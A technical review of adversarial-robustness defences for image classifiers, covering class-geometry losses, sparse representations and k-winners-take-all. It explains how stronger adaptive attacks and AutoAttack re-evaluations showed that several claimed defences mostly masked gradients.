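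$$L_{PC} = \|h - w_y\| - \frac{1}{k-1} \sum_{j \neq y} \left( \|h - w_j\| + \|w_y - w_j\| \right)$$

Mustafa and colleagues added a term to the usual classification loss that trains the network to move each image's representation towards the centre of its class and away from the other centres, and to move the centres apart. They applied it at three depths of a 110-layer ResNet. Accuracy under their PGD attack was 27.2% with the term at all three depths, compared with 13.6% at only the deepest.

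They also gave a reason why separation should work. From one image, an attacker can reach a set of representations within the budget, and λ is the largest distance from the middle of this set to any point in it. If the closest images of different classes are more than 2λ apart, their sets can't overlap, and the network can classify every attacked image correctly. The argument is sound, but the loss only increases the distance between classes and doesn't limit λ.

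The loss even falls when the network stretches small changes. If two class centres lie on a line at 0 and 10, and an image of the first class lies at 2, the loss is 2 − (8 + 10) = −16. Multiplying all these positions by ten lowers the loss to −160 but doesn't make the network any harder to fool.

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, avoided this problem by choosing the centres before training and never moving them. In their main experiments, all centres have length 10 and the angles between them are as large as possible, which gives the same simplex as neural collapse. The Max-Mahalanobis centre loss, or MMC loss, is half the squared distance from an image's representation to the centre of its class:

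$$L_{MMC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\|h - \mu_y\|^2$$

The network then predicts the class with the nearest centre. Pang and colleagues started from evidence that robust learning needs more training data than ordinary learning. They couldn't add images, so they tried to pack the existing ones more densely, hoping to give the network enough neighbours of the same class around each image to learn from. Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, doesn't do this because it depends only on the differences between logits and keeps falling as representations move outwards.

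Verma and Swami (2019) separated the classes in the output instead. They gave each class a code of zeros and ones, trained a group of networks to predict one digit each, and chose the class with the closest code. If the codes differ in many digits, an attacker has to flip several of them to change the answer.

All three methods seemed to work on CIFAR-10 at or very near the usual budget of 8/255. Under PGD, the prototype loss raised accuracy from 0.01% to 27.2%, and the MMC loss raised it from 3.6% to 24.8%. Both networks stayed above 90% accuracy on clean images. The claimed accuracy of the codes under attack was 57%. Mustafa et al. and Pang et al. had also run attacks adapted to their own losses.

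### Two ways to re-test a defence

Tramèr and colleagues designed a separate attack for each of thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences, including the MMC loss and the codes. Where several defences shared an idea, they chose only one. They reported results for all thirteen, not just the weakest. For each defence, they read the paper and the code, listed reasons why the original tests might have missed an attack, and tried the simplest attack that could exploit those gaps, usually ordinary gradient descent on a better loss. They contacted the creators of every defence, and all but one group replied and accepted that the attacks worked.

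Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, did the opposite and built one fixed test for every defence. Their AutoAttack, the source of the RobustBench figures, runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss. It begins with large steps, halves them when the loss stops rising steadily, and continues from the best point found so far.
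- Auto-PGD on a new loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction.
- Square Attack, which changes square patches of the image at random and needs no gradients.

The new loss is there because cross-entropy can stop giving useful gradients when the logits are far apart. For a true class *y* and a target class *t*, it is

$$-\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{(1)} - \frac{1}{2}\left(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\right)}$$

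where $z_{(i)}$ is the *i*-th largest logit. The numerator is the true class's lead over the target. The denominator measures how spread out the top logits are, so multiplying all logits by 100 doesn't change the loss.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components. Accuracy under attack was lower than claimed for all but one, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for 8. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test.

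| Method | Claimed accuracy under attack | Re-measured accuracy | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype conformity loss | 32.32% | 0.28% | Croce and Hein |
| MMC loss | 31.4% | 0.00% | Croce and Hein |
| MMC loss | about 24% | under 0.5% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% | Tramèr and colleagues |

Croce and Hein list 32.32% as the figure Mustafa and colleagues had claimed. It matches none of the PGD results in Mustafa and colleagues' paper, so the network Croce and Hein tested may have been trained somewhat differently.

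### Why the original tests missed the attacks

The MMC loss masked gradients, and its geometry explains how. With ten centres of length 10 in a simplex, the squared distance between any two is 222. If each logit is minus the squared distance to a centre, an image mapped exactly to its class's centre has a logit of 0 for that class and −222 for every other class. Tramèr and colleagues found a similar pattern when they inspected the network, with the largest logit near 0 and the rest near −200.

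Such logits give each wrong class a probability of about $10^{-96}$. Single-precision arithmetic rounds this to zero, which makes the gradient of the cross-entropy loss exactly zero, so PGD stays where it started. In Croce and Hein's test, Auto-PGD left the MMC network with 89.48% accuracy when it used cross-entropy and 0.00% when it used the new loss.

Pang and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem and attacked the MMC loss directly. Their untargeted attack pushed an image's representation away from the centre of its own class. This can raise the attack's loss without bringing an error any closer, because the representation can move away from all the centres and still be nearest to its own. Their targeted attack pulled the representation towards the centre of a wrong class, and accuracy under it was 26.6%. Tramèr and colleagues used nearly the same loss but tried every wrong class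 for each image, and accuracy fell below 0.5%. Trying every class probably explains much of the gap, since one wrong class may be out of reach while another is close, though other settings could also have differed.

The version of the MMC paper that reports these two attacks did include adaptive tests, but they weren't strong enough. Tramèr and colleagues wrote that the paper had none, which isn't true of this version. Pang and colleagues also tried an attack that estimates gradients from random samples. As they raised the number of samples from 128 to 8,192, accuracy fell from 57% to 37%. They took this as a sign that accuracy was converging to the PGD result and that the robustness was real, but it could equally have meant that the attack was still too weak.

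The comparison of different centres has the same problem. Accuracy under PGD was 18.4% with randomly placed centres and 24.8% with the optimal ones. Since a stronger attack reduces the optimal version's accuracy to zero, the difference probably arises because PGD finds fewer of the adversarial examples that exist when the centres are optimal, rather than because better spacing makes the network more robust.

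The codes had a more obvious warning sign, which was that the network kept nearly 40% accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 0.5. That budget is enough to turn every image into the same plain grey, so the attack must have been failing. Tramèr and colleagues traced the failure to a series of logarithms and exponentials that made the gradients numerically unstable. Removing those steps and using a different loss brought accuracy below 20% at the usual budget. Targeting each wrong class, with five random starts per class, brought it below 5%.

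The prototype loss seems to have looked robust mainly because the original attack was weak. Mustafa and colleagues ran PGD for ten steps of ε/10, so a pixel that started at one edge of the budget could only get back to its original value. Tramèr and colleagues found the same settings in the tests of another defence, a group of networks trained to make diverse predictions. Tripling the step size cut that defence's accuracy from 48% to 26%, and running 250 steps cut it to 10%. For the prototype loss, Auto-PGD on plain cross-entropy was enough to cut accuracy to 8.16%.

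Mustafa and colleagues had checked for the usual signs of gradient masking and found none. PGD did more damage than a one-step attack, attacks with access to the weights did more than attacks without it, and accuracy fell to zero as the perturbation budget grew. Adding the prototype loss to the attack's objective barely changed the result, from 27.2% to 27.1%. Such signs are useful when they appear, but their absence is weak evidence of robustness, because a fragile network can also produce all of these results if the attack stops too early.

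### Separating robust from fragile information

Disentanglement defences start from the distinction between robust and non-robust features. In *Adversarial Robustness through Disentangled Representations*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2021) train a component to extract the robust part of a representation from both a clean image and an attacked one, then align the two parts. They argue from theory that separating and aligning these parts well should reduce the loss of clean accuracy that robust training usually causes. In *Exploring Robust Features for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2023) split the representation into non-robust features, domain-specific features, and robust features, which stay the same when an attacker alters the image.

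This approach has a better rationale than pushing classes apart. Aligning the representations of a clean image and its attacked version limits how far an attack can move the representation (λ), which the prototype loss does not include. TRADES similarly aligns the network's predictions for the two images.

But the alignment covers only the attacks used in training. If those attacks are weak, the extracted part can look stable and still shift a lot under stronger ones. It may also be impossible to separate robust features cleanly from fragile ones if, as Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon argued, some fragile features are tied to the patterns behind robust ones.

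Both methods appeared after the two re-evaluations, and nobody seems to have independently tested Yang and colleagues' method. A good test would attack the extracted robust part directly, because an attacker gains nothing by changing information that the classifier ignores. It would also compare the method with ordinary adversarial training on the same attacked images, because most of the method's robustness might come from training on those images.

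### Training one layer at a time

Ren, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, control the spacing of classes in every layer. Their network has three hidden layers of 1,000 units each. They train the first layer for ten epochs, freeze it, train the second, and so on, without sending any error signal back through the whole network. Each layer has its own loss:

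$$L_{\text{local}} = \beta L_{CE} + \left| \frac{d_F}{d_B} - \alpha \right|$$

Here $d_F$ measures the squared distances between images of different classes, and $d_B$ those between images of the same class. The cross-entropy term $L_{CE}$ comes from a random linear classifier that is attached to the layer and stays fixed while the layer is trained. After training all three layers, the method trains a final classifier on top.

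The second term penalizes any departure from a chosen ratio α, in either direction, so it doesn't push classes as far apart as possible. The paper's formulas add up distances over all pairs, but its values of α make sense only if the distances are averaged. With ten classes of equal size, there are about nine times as many pairs from different classes as from the same class, so a ratio of sums could hardly fall below nine.

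If the ratio is computed from averages and the classes are the same size, it equals 1 + *D*/*W*, where *D* is the average squared distance between class means and *W* is the average squared distance between two images of the same class. In one network for MNIST, the targets for the three layers were 1.8, 1.05 and 2.62. At the target of 1.05, *D* would be 5% of *W*, so the classes in the middle layer would be almost completely mixed. That is closer to the entangled hidden layers of Frosst and colleagues than to the maximal separation of Mustafa and colleagues.

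Ren and colleagues tested the method on MNIST and on CIFAR-10 images that they converted to greyscale and shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels. They compared the layer-wise network with one of the same shape trained in the usual way. As the attacks grew stronger, the layer-wise network lost accuracy more slowly, and classifiers attached to deeper layers were more robust than those attached to earlier ones. Ren and colleagues show these results only as curves, averaged over ten runs, and don't name the dataset in the caption.

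The attacks were the one-step fast gradient sign method and random Gaussian noise, with no PGD, AutoAttack or adaptive attack. Robustness to noise is weak evidence of robustness to an attacker, as Su and colleagues' collapsed networks showed, and robustness to one-step attacks is not much better evidence. Mustafa and colleagues' network kept 67.7% accuracy under the same one-step method, but only 27.2% under their own fairly weak version of PGD.

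Ren and colleagues also chose the best values of α and β for each layer, and they don't describe any comparable tuning of the ordinary network. To further support their claim of robustness, they argue that the way variance falls off across directions in each layer indicates a smooth representation. But Alqithami's example with narrow spikes shows that a network can have well-behaved representations of the data and still change abruptly at inputs very close to the data. The robustness claim is therefore untested, though not refuted. Running AutoAttack on such a small network would take little effort.

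### Does better class geometry add to adversarial training?

Pang and colleagues made the most direct comparison, adversarially training the same kind of network with and without the MMC loss. When they trained on untargeted attacks, the MMC loss raised accuracy under PGD from 53.9% to 55.0%. When they trained on targeted attacks, it raised accuracy from 47.8% to 53.5%. At double the attack budget, 16/255, the networks trained on targeted attacks scored 16.0% without the MMC loss and 45.1% with it. That should have been a warning, because the larger budget lowered the MMC network's accuracy by only about 8 points, compared with 32 for the other network.

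Croce and Hein tested the network with a claimed accuracy of 55.0% and measured 43.48%. Auto-PGD on cross-entropy reduced its accuracy only to 57.07%, so the training loss made cross-entropy a poor objective for attacks even after adversarial training.

| Training method | Architecture | Claimed accuracy under attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with MMC loss | ResNet-32 | 55.0% | 43.48% |
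| Adversarial training with metric learning | WideResNet-34-10 | 50.03% | 47.41% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | WideResNet-34-10 | 47.04% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | 56.43% | 53.08% |

They didn't test the matching network without the MMC loss. Mądry and colleagues' network lost three points under AutoAttack. If Pang and colleagues' plain network had also lost three, it would have kept about 51%, and the MMC loss would have lowered robustness by roughly seven points. This is only a guess, but it fits a pattern that Tramèr and colleagues describe, in which many defences combined with adversarial training end up less robust than adversarial training alone. If a defence keeps the attack used in training from finding adversarial examples, the network never learns to resist them.

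Metric learning looks more promising. It trains a network to place images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, and Mao and colleagues (2019) combined it with adversarial training. AutoAttack lowered their network's reported robust accuracy by only 2.6 points, so its robustness is mostly real. The network also beat Mądry and colleagues' network, which has the same architecture, by 3.4 points. But the two groups trained their networks separately, and other training details can matter just as much. TRADES, which has no term for class geometry, did better than both, with 53.08% accuracy under AutoAttack.

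The prototype loss is harder to judge. Mustafa and colleagues reported 46.7% accuracy under PGD and 91.9% clean accuracy when they added adversarial training. Adversarial training normally lowers clean accuracy, but theirs was higher than their ordinary network's 90.8%, perhaps because the attacks they trained on were too easy. Croce and Hein list only one network with this loss, and neither its clean accuracy nor its claimed robustness matches the adversarially trained version, so that version may never have been tested against a strong attack.

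Class geometry might therefore add a few points to adversarial training, but none of these results demonstrates it. Other small changes to training give gains of the same size. In the baselines of *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026), perturbing the network's weights as well as its inputs during training raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 51.63% to 53.57% for standard adversarial training and from 52.92% to 55.85% for TRADES. Accuracy in these baselines typically varied by about half a point between runs. To detect a gain of one or two points from a geometric loss, researchers would have to train several networks with it and several without, keep everything else the same, and attack them all with both AutoAttack and an attack designed for that loss.

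## Do sparse activations protect a network?

Sparsity limits how much an attacker can gain from many small changes to the input, and in simple models this gives provable protection. In deep networks, the best-known defence built on sparse activations only hid the gradients that attackers use, and a suitable attack reduced its accuracy to zero. Researchers have tested other networks with sparse features mostly on random noise or mislabelled data, and these tests are weak evidence of how the networks would handle attacks.

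### Why small changes add up

The case for sparsity starts with a linear classifier, which computes a score $w \cdot x$ and chooses between two classes by its sign. An attacker who can change every input value by up to ε adds a change *e*, and the score moves by

$$w \cdot e = \sum_i w_i e_i \leq \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon \|w\|_1$$

The attacker reaches this limit by moving each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The sum of the absolute weights is the L1 norm of *w*. *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* (Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues, 2018) points out that this norm grows in proportion to the number of inputs if the average absolute weight stays the same. With 784 pixels and an average absolute weight of 0.01, changes of 0.1 per pixel can move the score by 0.78.

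Suppose *w* = (1, −2, 1, −2) and *x* = (0.5, 0, 0, 0), so the score is 0.5. The L1 norm of *w* is 6, so with ε = 0.1 the attacker can lower the score by 0.6. The attacked input is (0.4, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1), and its score is −0.1, so it is misclassified.

If the system keeps only the largest value of the input and sets the others to zero before it computes the score, the attacked input becomes (0.4, 0, 0, 0) and the score is 0.4. Zeroing the other values removes three of the attacker's four changes, including the two that did most of the damage.

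This protection ends when the attacker can change which value is kept. With ε = 0.3, the attacker can submit (0.2, 0.3, 0, 0). The system keeps the 0.3 and discards the 0.2, so the score is −0.6. The attacker can lower the original 0.5 by ε and raise another value by ε, so the 0.5 is safe only while it is more than twice ε.

Keeping few values helps less against L2 attacks, which can move the score by ε times the L2 norm of *w*. If all weights are about the same size, keeping 2% of the values reduces the L1 norm to about 2% of its original size, but the L2 norm only to about 14%, the square root of 2%.

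### Keeping a few coefficients of an image

Most photographs are approximately sparse in some descriptions, even though few of their pixels are exactly zero. A wavelet transform, for example, measures how strongly an image matches each of many small patterns $\psi_k$, and most of the resulting coefficients are close to zero. *Combating Adversarial Attacks Using Sparse Representations* (Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues, 2018) puts a sparsifying front end before the classifier. The front end computes all *N* coefficients, keeps the *K* largest, and rebuilds the image from them.

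The attacker can change coefficient *k* by at most ε times the L1 norm of $\psi_k$. The front end therefore keeps the same coefficients as long as the smallest one it keeps, $c_{\min}$, satisfies

$$c_{\min} > 2\varepsilon \max_k \|\psi_k\|_1$$

If this holds, the attack reaches the classifier only through the patterns that the front end keeps. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues found that, averaged over randomly chosen linear classifiers, the front end reduces the shift in the score to about *K*/*N* of what it would otherwise be when the attacker knows only the classifier. When the attacker also knows the front end, the fraction is *K*/*N* times a term that grows slowly with *N*.

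The second result requires each pattern to cover only a few pixels. Keeping 2% of the patterns reduces the L2 norm of typical weights to about 14% of its original value. If the remaining weight is still spread over the whole image, the L1 norm also falls only to about 14%. It gets close to 2% only if that weight is concentrated in a few pixels.

They extended the argument to deep networks by treating them as locally linear. A network with ReLUs computes a linear function of its input as long as no unit switches on or off, so its weight vector near one image can differ from its weight vector near another. An attacker can compute the vector near a given image for each wrong class and target the class that is easiest to reach. The table shows their results on MNIST.

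| Classifier and budget | Attack | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy with front end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, digits 3 and 7, ε = 0.12 | knows only the classifier | 0% | 97.31% |
| Linear, digits 3 and 7, ε = 0.12 | also knows the front end | 0% | 94.62% |
| Four-layer network, ε = 0.25 | fast gradient sign method | 19.45% | 89.75% |
| Four-layer network, ε = 0.25 | knows only the classifier | 8.87% | 88.76% |
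| Four-layer network, ε = 0.25 | also knows the front end | 8.87% | 84.04% |

These gains are large, and the test is better than many because it includes an attacker who knows the front end. But the formula for that attack assumes that the front end keeps the same coefficients. In the example with four values and ε = 0.3, such an attack would only lower the first value to 0.2, and the classifier would still be right. To fool the classifier, the attacker has to make a different value survive.

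In the test of the four-layer network, the condition for the front end to keep the same coefficients almost certainly failed. A typical wavelet pattern measures contrast, so its positive and negative weights sum to zero. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, its coefficient can't exceed half its L1 norm. At ε = 0.25, the condition requires every coefficient the front end keeps to be larger than half the largest L1 norm of any pattern. No contrast coefficient can be that large. The condition is stricter than necessary, so the front end might still have kept the same coefficients on many images, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

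The longer paper states that the defence withstands the gradient approximation techniques of Athalye and colleagues. A harder test would run many steps of PGD through the front end and let the attack swap coefficients.

What happened to a similar defence shows why that test matters. In *Thwarting Adversarial Examples*, Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas (2018) proposed a defence against L0 attacks, which can change a limited number of pixels by any amount. Their algorithm recovers the largest Fourier coefficients of a signal even if a few of its values have been corrupted, and the defence rebuilds the attacked image from those coefficients. They reported success against two L0 attacks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and against adversarial patches on ImageNet.

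Tramèr and colleagues found that these tests had attacked the classifier alone, then used the front end to clean the resulting images. Every step of the front end has a usable derivative, so they ran a standard L0 attack on the front end and classifier together. On MNIST, the attack needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with about 15 for an undefended classifier.

The original claim was also suspicious on its own. Bafna and colleagues had reported over 75% accuracy on MNIST when an attacker could change 55 pixels. But changing 25 pixels can be enough to make a person see a different digit, so the original label may no longer be correct for many of the attacked images.

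### Sparse principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the training images vary most. Each direction is a weighted sum of all the pixels. Sparse PCA forces most of those weights to zero, so each direction uses only a few pixels. In *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025) compared the two as front ends to neural network classifiers.

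If a linear classifier follows the front end, its exact robustness is easy to calculate. Let the rows of *W* be the components and *u* the weights that the classifier gives them. The vector $W^\top u$ then holds the total weight on each pixel, and it plays the part that *w* played above. If $m(x)$ is the margin, the distance of the score from zero on the correct side, no attack smaller than these radii can change the answer:

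$$\varepsilon_\infty = \frac{m(x)}{\|W^\top u\|_1}, \qquad \varepsilon_2 = \frac{m(x)}{\|W^\top u\|_2}$$

Suppose there is one component, with a classifier weight of 1. If it is spread evenly over four pixels, it is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and has an L1 norm of 2. If it uses a single pixel, it is (1, 0, 0, 0) and has an L1 norm of 1. With a margin of 0.4, the certified L-infinity radius is 0.2 for the first and 0.4 for the second. The certified L2 radius is 0.4 for both, because both have an L2 norm of 1.

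Steunou and colleagues argue that sparsity shrinks both norms in general, but this doesn't follow. They define every component to have length one in both methods, so zeros in some places mean larger weights elsewhere. With several components, the sparse version can have a larger L1 norm. For example, if a classifier on two pixels gives weight 1 to each of two components, the sparse components (1, 0) and (0, 1) put a total weight of (1, 1) on the pixels, with an L1 norm of 2. The dense components (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) give (1.41, 0), with an L1 norm of 1.41.

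For L2 attacks, their general bound if anything favours ordinary PCA. PCA's components are at right angles to each other, so the L2 norm of $W^\top u$ always equals that of $u$. Their formulation of sparse PCA doesn't require this, and the norm can be larger when unit-length components aren't at right angles.

In the experiments, a small network with two hidden layers followed the front end, so the exact radii don't apply. Steunou and colleagues used MNIST and a two-class task of telling airplanes from frogs in greyscale CIFAR-10 images. They kept 100 to 200 components, and each sparse component on MNIST used about 5% of the pixels. The attacks were the fast gradient sign method, PGD with 40 steps, an iterative method with momentum, and Square Attack with 5,000 queries.

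On MNIST, sparse PCA did better than ordinary PCA at every L-infinity budget. Under the one-step attack at ε = 0.1, accuracy was above 95% with sparse PCA and below 80% with ordinary PCA. At ε = 0.2, it was around 70% with sparse PCA and close to chance with ordinary PCA. The difference was even larger under the iterative attacks. The airplane and frog task showed the same pattern with lower accuracy overall. The advantage was smaller for L2 attacks on MNIST and slight under Square Attack, which uses no gradients.

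The benefit could be real, since a linear projection followed by a small ReLU network has no obvious mechanism for masking gradients. But it's uncertain whether smaller norms explain it. With 200 components using about 39 pixels each, the average MNIST pixel feeds about ten components, so the combined weights need not be sparse. Steunou and colleagues recommend measuring certified radii for linear classifiers, which would help settle this, but they report only accuracy under attack. They also don't compare sparse PCA with adversarial training.

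### Codes in which units compete

Sparse coding chooses its active units by competition. It describes an input as a combination of a few patterns, called atoms, from a learned dictionary *D*. Each column of *D* is one atom of length one, and there can be more atoms than input dimensions, so their directions can overlap as features do in superposition. The code for an input *x* is

$$z(x) = \arg\min_z \; \tfrac{1}{2}\|x - Dz\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

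The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second adds a penalty of λ for each unit of activity, which keeps most entries of *z* at zero.

A layer of units can solve this problem by repeated updates. Each unit takes the projection of the input onto its atom, $D_i \cdot x$, and subtracts what the other active units already account for:

$$D_i \cdot x - \sum_{j \neq i} (D_i \cdot D_j)\, z_j$$

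If the result is within λ of zero, the unit outputs zero. Otherwise, it outputs the result moved towards zero by λ. Subtracting the sum is a form of lateral inhibition, in which active units suppress others with similar directions. The sum has the same form as the interference in an ordinary readout, so subtracting it is meant to remove that interference directly.

Suppose two atoms have an inner product of 0.8 and the input equals the first atom. Projection gives 1 for the first unit and a false signal of 0.8 for the second. Sparse coding with λ = 0.1 gives 0.9 for the first unit. The second unit then receives 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.08, which is below 0.1, so its activation is zero.

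It stays silent only by a margin of 0.02. Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, based a guarantee on this margin, which they call the encoder gap. For every unit, they calculate how far it is from switching on:

$$\lambda - |D_i \cdot (x - Dz)|$$

This value is zero for the active units. The gap $\tau_s(x)$ is the (*s*+1)-th smallest of these values. If exactly *s* units are active, the gap is how far the nearest inactive unit is from becoming active.

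A linear classifier then reads the code. Sulam and colleagues proved that no L2 change of length up to ν can alter its answer if

$$\nu \leq \min\left\{ \frac{\tau_s(x)}{2}, \; \frac{\rho_x \sqrt{1 - \eta_s}}{c_W} \right\}$$

Here $\rho_x$ is the classifier's lead for the predicted class, and $c_W$ is the largest distance between the weight vectors of two classes. $\eta_s$ measures how far any *s* atoms are from being at right angles, and is zero if they all are. The first limit prevents the attack from activating too many new units, and the second prevents it from moving the code far enough to change the class.

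Overlap between atoms weakens both limits. In the example with two atoms, the gap is λ times one minus the overlap, so an overlap of 0.8 gives a gap of 0.02, and an overlap of 0.2 would give 0.08. With the larger overlap and *s* = 1, the guarantee covers only changes up to 0.01, however confident the classifier is. The guarantee is conservative, since the second unit doesn't switch on until the change reaches about 0.033.

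Competition also has a drawback when both atoms are active, because separating two similar patterns magnifies the small differences between them. With an overlap of 0.8, a change in the input can move the code by up to 2.2 times the length of that change.

A higher λ can widen the gap, but the gap can't exceed λ, so the certified radius can't exceed λ/2. A higher λ also makes the code coarser, which can lower accuracy. A larger *s*, which allows more active units, widens the gap too, but it increases $\eta_s$ because more atoms can then overlap.

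Sulam and colleagues tested the guarantee on artificial data with 120 atoms in 100 dimensions, where PGD never succeeded within the certified radius. On 200 MNIST test images, the share classified correctly with a guarantee was comparable to that of randomized smoothing, a standard method that classifies many noisy copies of an image. Smoothing works for any classifier, but its guarantee has a small chance of being wrong and takes much more computation.

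The MNIST model doesn't test superposition, though. It had 256 atoms for images with 784 pixels, so all the atoms could be at right angles to each other, and the training loss penalized overlap. The guarantee therefore supports sparse codes with little overlap, but doesn't show that sparsity makes heavy overlap safe.

Sulam and colleagues also bounded the difference between a model's robust loss on its training data and on new data. For MNIST, with 60,000 training images and 256 atoms, the bound is at least 1.8 times the largest possible loss, so it gives no information.

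### Keeping only the strongest units

One way to get sparse activations with less computation is to keep the *k* largest outputs of a layer and set the rest to zero. Ahmad and Scheinkman (2019), in *How Can We Be So Dense?*, combined such layers with sparse connections. They argued that sparse patterns in high dimensions rarely resemble each other by chance. Suppose each pattern has four active units, and two patterns match if they share at least two. Two random patterns match about 0.7% of the time with 100 units, but only about 0.007% of the time with 1,000. A layer with many units can therefore match quite distorted versions of a pattern without confusing it with others.

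They tested this by making randomly chosen pixels nearly white, up to half of each MNIST digit image. Their best sparse network classified 94% of the images correctly on average across eleven noise levels, including zero, and the best dense network 88%. Without noise, the dense network was slightly better, at 99.31% against 99.09%. Sparse networks also did better on spoken words mixed with white noise. But one variant, with sparse connections and dense outputs in its last hidden layer, did worse on noisy digits than any fully dense network.

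The theory and the tests both concern random changes, not adversarial attacks. The noise results are probably a poor guide to how these networks handle an attacker, judging by what happened to a defence with the same kind of layer.

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, replaced every ReLU in a network with this operation, keeping a fixed share γ of each layer's outputs. Their best results came from γ = 0.1. They mainly wanted to make the network's gradient useless to an attacker, rather than to filter out small changes.

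For example, suppose two units have values 0.50 and 0.49, the next layer weights them by 3 and −1, and only the larger unit stays active (*k* = 1). The first unit is active, so the score is 1.5. Based on the gradient, lowering the first unit by 0.02 should reduce the score only to 1.44. But that change makes the second unit the active one, and the score drops to −0.49. The gradient predicts the score correctly only if the first unit falls by less than 0.01, the gap between the two units.

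Xiao and colleagues proved that in a sufficiently wide layer with random weights, small changes to the input's direction almost always alter which units win. They also argued that the resulting jumps do little harm during training, because the loss is a sum over many images and a small change to the weights causes jumps for only a few of them. Training with γ below 0.2 was slow, so they started with a larger γ and gradually reduced it.

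They tested ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of about 8/255, using several gradient attacks and adversarial examples transferred from another network. Networks with k-winners-take-all were more accurate than ReLU networks under the most damaging attack, for every training method they tried. With TRADES, for example, accuracy was 55.0%, compared with 49.8% for ReLU.

| Training | ReLU, tests by Xiao and colleagues | k-winners, tests by Xiao and colleagues | k-winners, adaptive attack by Tramèr and colleagues |
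|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 13.1% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 43.6% | 50.7% | 0.16% |

Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. When they plotted the loss along a random direction, they saw flat stretches with sudden jumps between them, even for changes of less than 0.1%, so the gradient at any point described the loss only on the stretch containing that point.

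Tramèr and colleagues therefore estimated the average slope over a wider region. This average includes the jumps, so it shows which direction leads to an error overall. They used 20,000 random changes around the current image at each of 100 steps, or about two million evaluations per image, which takes a lot of computation but is not complicated. They also suggest making adversarial examples on a less sparse copy of the network and transferring them, as in an earlier attack on stochastic activation pruning, a defence that switches units off at random.

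After adversarial training, the k-winners network kept almost no accuracy under strong attacks, while a ReLU network trained the same way keeps more than 40%. PGD probably failed to find the most damaging input changes during training as well, as may have happened with the MMC loss.

Xiao and colleagues thought their defence differed from earlier ones that masked gradients, because they knew of no smooth approximation to k-winners-take-all and expected the errors in any approximation to build up from layer to layer. But the attack didn't need a smooth approximation. For a check that didn't use gradients, Xiao and colleagues relied on transferred adversarial examples. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) notes that this attacker could neither query the network nor use all of its training data. According to Tramèr and colleagues, even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the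 time, so such attacks can't refute a claim of 50% robust accuracy.

The way they combined attacks also made the network look more robust. Their summary figure is the accuracy under the single most damaging attack. Athalye and colleagues recommend using the best attack for each image, as AutoAttack does. The difference matters more when attacks succeed partly by luck, because different attacks then tend to succeed on different images.

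When Xiao and colleagues made their networks sparser by reducing γ from 0.2 to about 0.1, accuracy under PGD rose while clean accuracy barely changed. But according to their analysis, a smaller γ produces larger jumps, which make PGD less reliable. The trend therefore shows that sparser networks were harder to attack with PGD, and the adaptive attack suggests that they weren't more robust. The jumps can also create new errors, as in the two-unit example. With ReLUs, the score in that example would have moved from 1.01 to 0.95, and the answer would have stayed the same.

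Sparsity could still provide a smaller benefit in networks that are already robust. For example, part of the gain from MeanSparse survived an adaptive attack, though that gain adds to the benefit of adversarial training and doesn't replace it.

### Units that respond to one concept

Sparse features are often easier to interpret because each unit tends to respond to a single concept. Researchers call such units monosemantic, as opposed to polysemantic. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) reported that monosemantic features are also more robust to wrong labels, noisy inputs, unfamiliar data, and overfitting to small training sets. They did not list robustness to adversarial attacks.

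They started from a ResNet-18 trained without labels by contrastive learning, which places two altered versions of the same image close together and different images far apart. They made its features more monosemantic in two ways. In the first, they trained the network with non-negative outputs, which makes the outputs sparse and each unit respond almost only to images from one class. In the second, they passed the unchanged network's output through a sparse autoencoder. Then they froze the features and trained a linear classifier on them, giving some of the training images wrong labels.

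| ImageNet-100, share of wrong labels | Ordinary features | Sparse autoencoder | Non-negative training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.8% | 66.2% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 56.4% | 59.7% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 34.4% | 45.9% | 48.1% |

The classifier can still learn when 90% of the labels are wrong because the errors are spread over 99 other classes. In each class, 10% of the images have the correct label, while only about 0.9% have any particular wrong one. The classifier has to learn this pattern without memorizing the errors, and the sparse features seem to make that easier.

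Monosemantic features also gave higher accuracy on images with random noise, and the advantage grew as the noise increased. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network on 10% of the labelled images, keeping its outputs non-negative raised accuracy by 3.9 points. It also lowered accuracy on the training images, which again suggests less overfitting.

It's unclear how much of this comes from monosemanticity itself. Non-negative training makes the features sparser, gives each unit one meaning, and aligns the units with the classes, all at once. Any of these changes could help a linear classifier ignore wrong labels. Zhang and colleagues use Elhage and colleagues' toy model to argue that monosemantic features are better separated and so less prone to overfit noise, but they call this theoretical explanation preliminary.

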